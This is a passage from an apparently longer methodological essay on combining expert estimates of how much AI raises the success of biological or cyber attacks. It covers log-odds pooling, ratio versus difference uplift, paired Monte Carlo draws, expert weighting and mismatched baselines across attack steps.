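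Tammet and colleagues show that log-odds pooling is exactly right when two experts have independent evidence and both overstate it by doubling the log-odds. A misuse panel has little reason to expect that error. In their simulation of an ambiguous question, log-odds pooling scored almost as well as the ordinary average, so the choice between them may matter little for middling probabilities, but it matters far more for the tiny probabilities common in estimates of biological attacks.

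Some forecasters also *extremize* the pooled probability by pushing it away from 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites research showing that the linear pool is on average not extreme enough, and ties the case for adjusting it to how much of the experts' information is private rather than shared. When several people each reach 80% from separate evidence, their combined evidence may justify more than 80%.

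This reasoning does not apply well to uplift. The answer "26 of 100 attempts" is an estimate of a frequency, and an expert could be nearly certain that it is right. Doubling the log-odds would change 26% to 11% and 40% to 31%, so the uplift would grow from 14 points to 20 even if every expert had given those same two figures. An analyst can make a similar mistake by treating the supplied baseline as a prior, meaning a shared starting belief about a single event. Suppose two experts each say that AI raises the chance from 25% to 40%. Multiplying their odds and correcting for a 25% prior gives 57%, as if each expert had found a separate improvement, even though they agree on 40%.

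### Pool the levels or the uplifts?

The scale also matters when experts have different baselines. Suppose one expert estimates that AI raises the chance of an attack's success from 1% to 4%, and another estimates that it raises the chance from 10% to 20%. Their ratios are 4 and 2, so the mean ratio is 3. But the mean baseline is 5.5% and the mean level with AI is 12%, so the ratio of the means is about 2.18.

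| What the analyst pools | Baseline | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels, by ordinary average | 5.5% | 12.0% | 6.5 points | 2.18 |
| Levels, by geometric mean without rescaling | 3.2% | 8.9% | 5.8 points | 2.83 |
| Levels, by log-odds | 3.2% | 9.3% | 6.0 points | 2.86 |
| Ratios, by ordinary average | – | – | – | 3.00 |

The ratio of the means is itself a weighted average of the experts' ratios, in which each expert's weight is the baseline that he or she gave:

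(1 × 4 + 10 × 2) ÷ (1 + 10) = 2.18.

The expert who expects more successes therefore gets more weight, which suits a team that wants to know how many times larger the expected harm will be. Multiplying the mean baseline of 5.5% by the mean ratio of 3 would give 16.5%, well above 12%, the average of the experts' own estimates. The mean ratio is also unstable when a baseline is close to zero. If the lower baseline were 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean ratio would jump from 3 to 21, while the ratio of the means would rise only to 2.38.

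Differences cause less trouble because their mean equals the difference between the mean levels. For differences of 3 and 10 points, both are 6.5 points. The conflict over ratios also disappears if every expert uses the same supplied baseline, though supplying one has the drawbacks described earlier. For their cyber models, Murray and colleagues report the ratio of mean risk with AI to mean baseline risk, which is the appropriate ratio for expected damage.

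### Keeping each expert's answers together

Analysts usually pool whole distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and calculates a result from each draw. If it draws the baseline from one expert and the level with AI from another, it can produce combinations that none of the experts believes. The table shows this for the two experts above.

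| Baseline drawn | Uplift if the level with AI is 4% | Uplift if the level with AI is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 points | 19 points |
| 10% | −6 points | 10 points |

The experts estimate uplifts of 3 and 10 points. Unpaired draws keep the mean at 6.5 points, but in a quarter of them AI makes attacks less successful, and in another quarter the uplift is 19 points. The analyst would then report doubt about whether AI helps at all, which neither expert expressed.

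When a model multiplies several factors, averaging each factor across experts before multiplying can distort the mean too. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts a year with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 20 attempts with a 50% chance. Both expect ten successful attacks a year, but multiplying the average number of attempts (60) by the average chance of success (30%) gives 18.

Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking all the risk factors in each simulation draw from a single expert's distributions, with every expert equally likely to be picked. This is in effect a linear pool of the experts' complete views with equal weights. The simulation therefore never combines one expert's success rate for a few skilled attackers with another expert's estimate that there will be many beginners.

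This keeps differences between experts intact, but it doesn't capture every connection within one expert's answers. An expert who misjudges how good companies' defences are will tend to be wrong about several steps in the same direction. Murray and colleagues chose not to use copulas, a statistical tool for linking uncertain quantities in this way, to keep their models simple. The panel's experts also didn't supply the baseline, so no expert's estimate of the risk with AI could be paired with their own baseline estimate. The error bars on the published ratios show uncertainty in the risk with AI relative to the *mean* baseline risk, so they leave out uncertainty about the baseline.

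The mixture can also be very lopsided. In the human panel's results, at least three-quarters of the simulated values for total risk were below the mean, which the team used to calculate uplift. A team with results like these should also report the median and find out which experts and factors produce the highest values.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is simpler than simulation, but it can erase disagreement. If one expert expects 10 to 20 successes and another expects 40 to 50, the averaged range is 25 to 35, which overlaps neither expert's range. A mixture would show two separate clusters. The clusters may reflect a real dispute, but they are also a good reason to check whether the experts used the same baseline.

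### Weighting the experts

A weight represents how much the team trusts an expert. Equal weights are simple and leave the team no room to favour the people it agrees with. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, object that ignoring performance means assuming that differences between experts come from chance and not from lasting differences in skill. Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts whose ranges on its seed questions are both accurate and informative.

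Uplift itself can't be used as a seed question, because it is the difference between a world with AI and one without it, and only one of those worlds can be observed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score to the uplift in a risk factor. Experts therefore have to be weighted by their answers to other questions, and an expert who knows last year's ransomware statistics may have no special insight into what AI will change.

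Trials come closest to a suitable test, because they measure success with and without AI on the same task. But estimates from small trials are imprecise. In the Active Site trial, a standard 95% confidence interval for the effect of LLM access on completing all three tasks runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points. An expert who forecast no effect would have scored better than one who forecast a 5-point gain, but the trial was too small to establish which forecast was closer to the truth.

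A short test also separates experts poorly. An expert whose "90%" ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of capturing at least nine of ten seed answers, and so of looking well calibrated.

Murray and colleagues suggest a partial check on the risk model as a whole. If the model predicts ten times as much damage as in the baseline, and consistent yearly statistics show no increase, that is significant evidence against the model. But it doesn't identify which part is wrong. The experts could have overestimated the uplift, or the model could have wrongly assumed that companies wouldn't improve their defences. A tenfold rise in damage would be weaker evidence for the model, since it could have causes other than AI.

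Weighting the experts can't fix answers that use different baselines. If Expert A gets a weight of 60% and Experts B and C get 20% each, the pooled uplift rises from 14 points to 16.4. The three experts still agree about every world, so the uplift rises only because the team has given more weight to Expert A's baseline, which has no AI. Equal weights are a reasonable default because anyone can learn so little about how well each expert estimates uplift. If the team has seed questions, it can show how much the result would change if it weighted the experts by their performance on them.

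### Mismatched steps

Answers can match perfectly within each step of an attack and still fail to match across steps. Suppose an attack has three steps. Each succeeds 20% of the time with no AI, 32% with existing AI and 40% with the new system, whatever happened at the step before. The new system doubles the chance of every step compared with no AI, so it multiplies the chance of the whole attack by

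2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Now suppose that the panel for the third step compared the new system with existing AI. Its ratio is 1.25, and the product becomes

2 × 2 × 1.25 = 5.

The experts within each panel may agree completely, so the spread of their answers may not reveal the problem. The result of 5 is the gain over a baseline in which attackers use existing AI for the third step and no AI for the other two. The total uplift from AI is 8, and the uplift over existing AI is 1.25³, or about 1.95. A developer who relied on the 5 when deciding on a release would overstate the system's effect by a factor of more than two, while a government interested in the total would understate it.

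Multiplying the third ratio by the 1.6 bridge corrects the total to 8. The team can find such errors by listing each step's comparator, date and conditions before multiplying. This matters most when the estimates come from different sources, such as old crime records for one step and a recent trial for another.

### Pooling despite some ambiguity

Since some ambiguity always remains, a team that insists on perfectly matched answers may never pool anything, and a panel of nine is too small to lose many members. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, stress that experts' judgements are valuable because hard data about many important uncertainties are so limited. A decision-maker who receives nine unpooled answers will probably combine them anyway, with less care. If the remaining ambiguity moves answers by a point or two while real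 opinions differ by 15, another month of clarification is a poor use of scarce experts' time. Small misreadings may also shift answers in different directions and partly cancel out.

Misreadings of the baseline often point the same way, so averaging may not remove them. Suppose the team wants the uplift over existing AI, which is 8 points, but a third of the panel compares the new system with no AI and answers 20. The expected average is then 12, whatever the panel's size. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, a panel of ten has a standard error of 4.7 points, which is large enough to hide the 4-point bias. A panel of 100 has a standard error of only 1.5 points, so its average looks more precise but is just as biased. Jackson and colleagues also point out that both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the parameters are contested in catastrophic AI risk.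 An average can summarise a dispute over parameter values, but if the experts are describing different scenarios, it may not correspond to any of them.

How much ambiguity a team can accept depends on the decision. The team can recalculate the uplift under each plausible reading of the baseline and see whether the recommended action changes. If a developer's rule requires extra safeguards above 5 points, then uplifts of 8, 14 and 20 all lead to the same action, and pooling answers that don't quite match does little harm. If the threshold is 10 points, the uplifts of 14 and 20 require safeguards but the uplift of 8, measured against existing AI, does not, so the team has to settle the baseline before pooling the answers.
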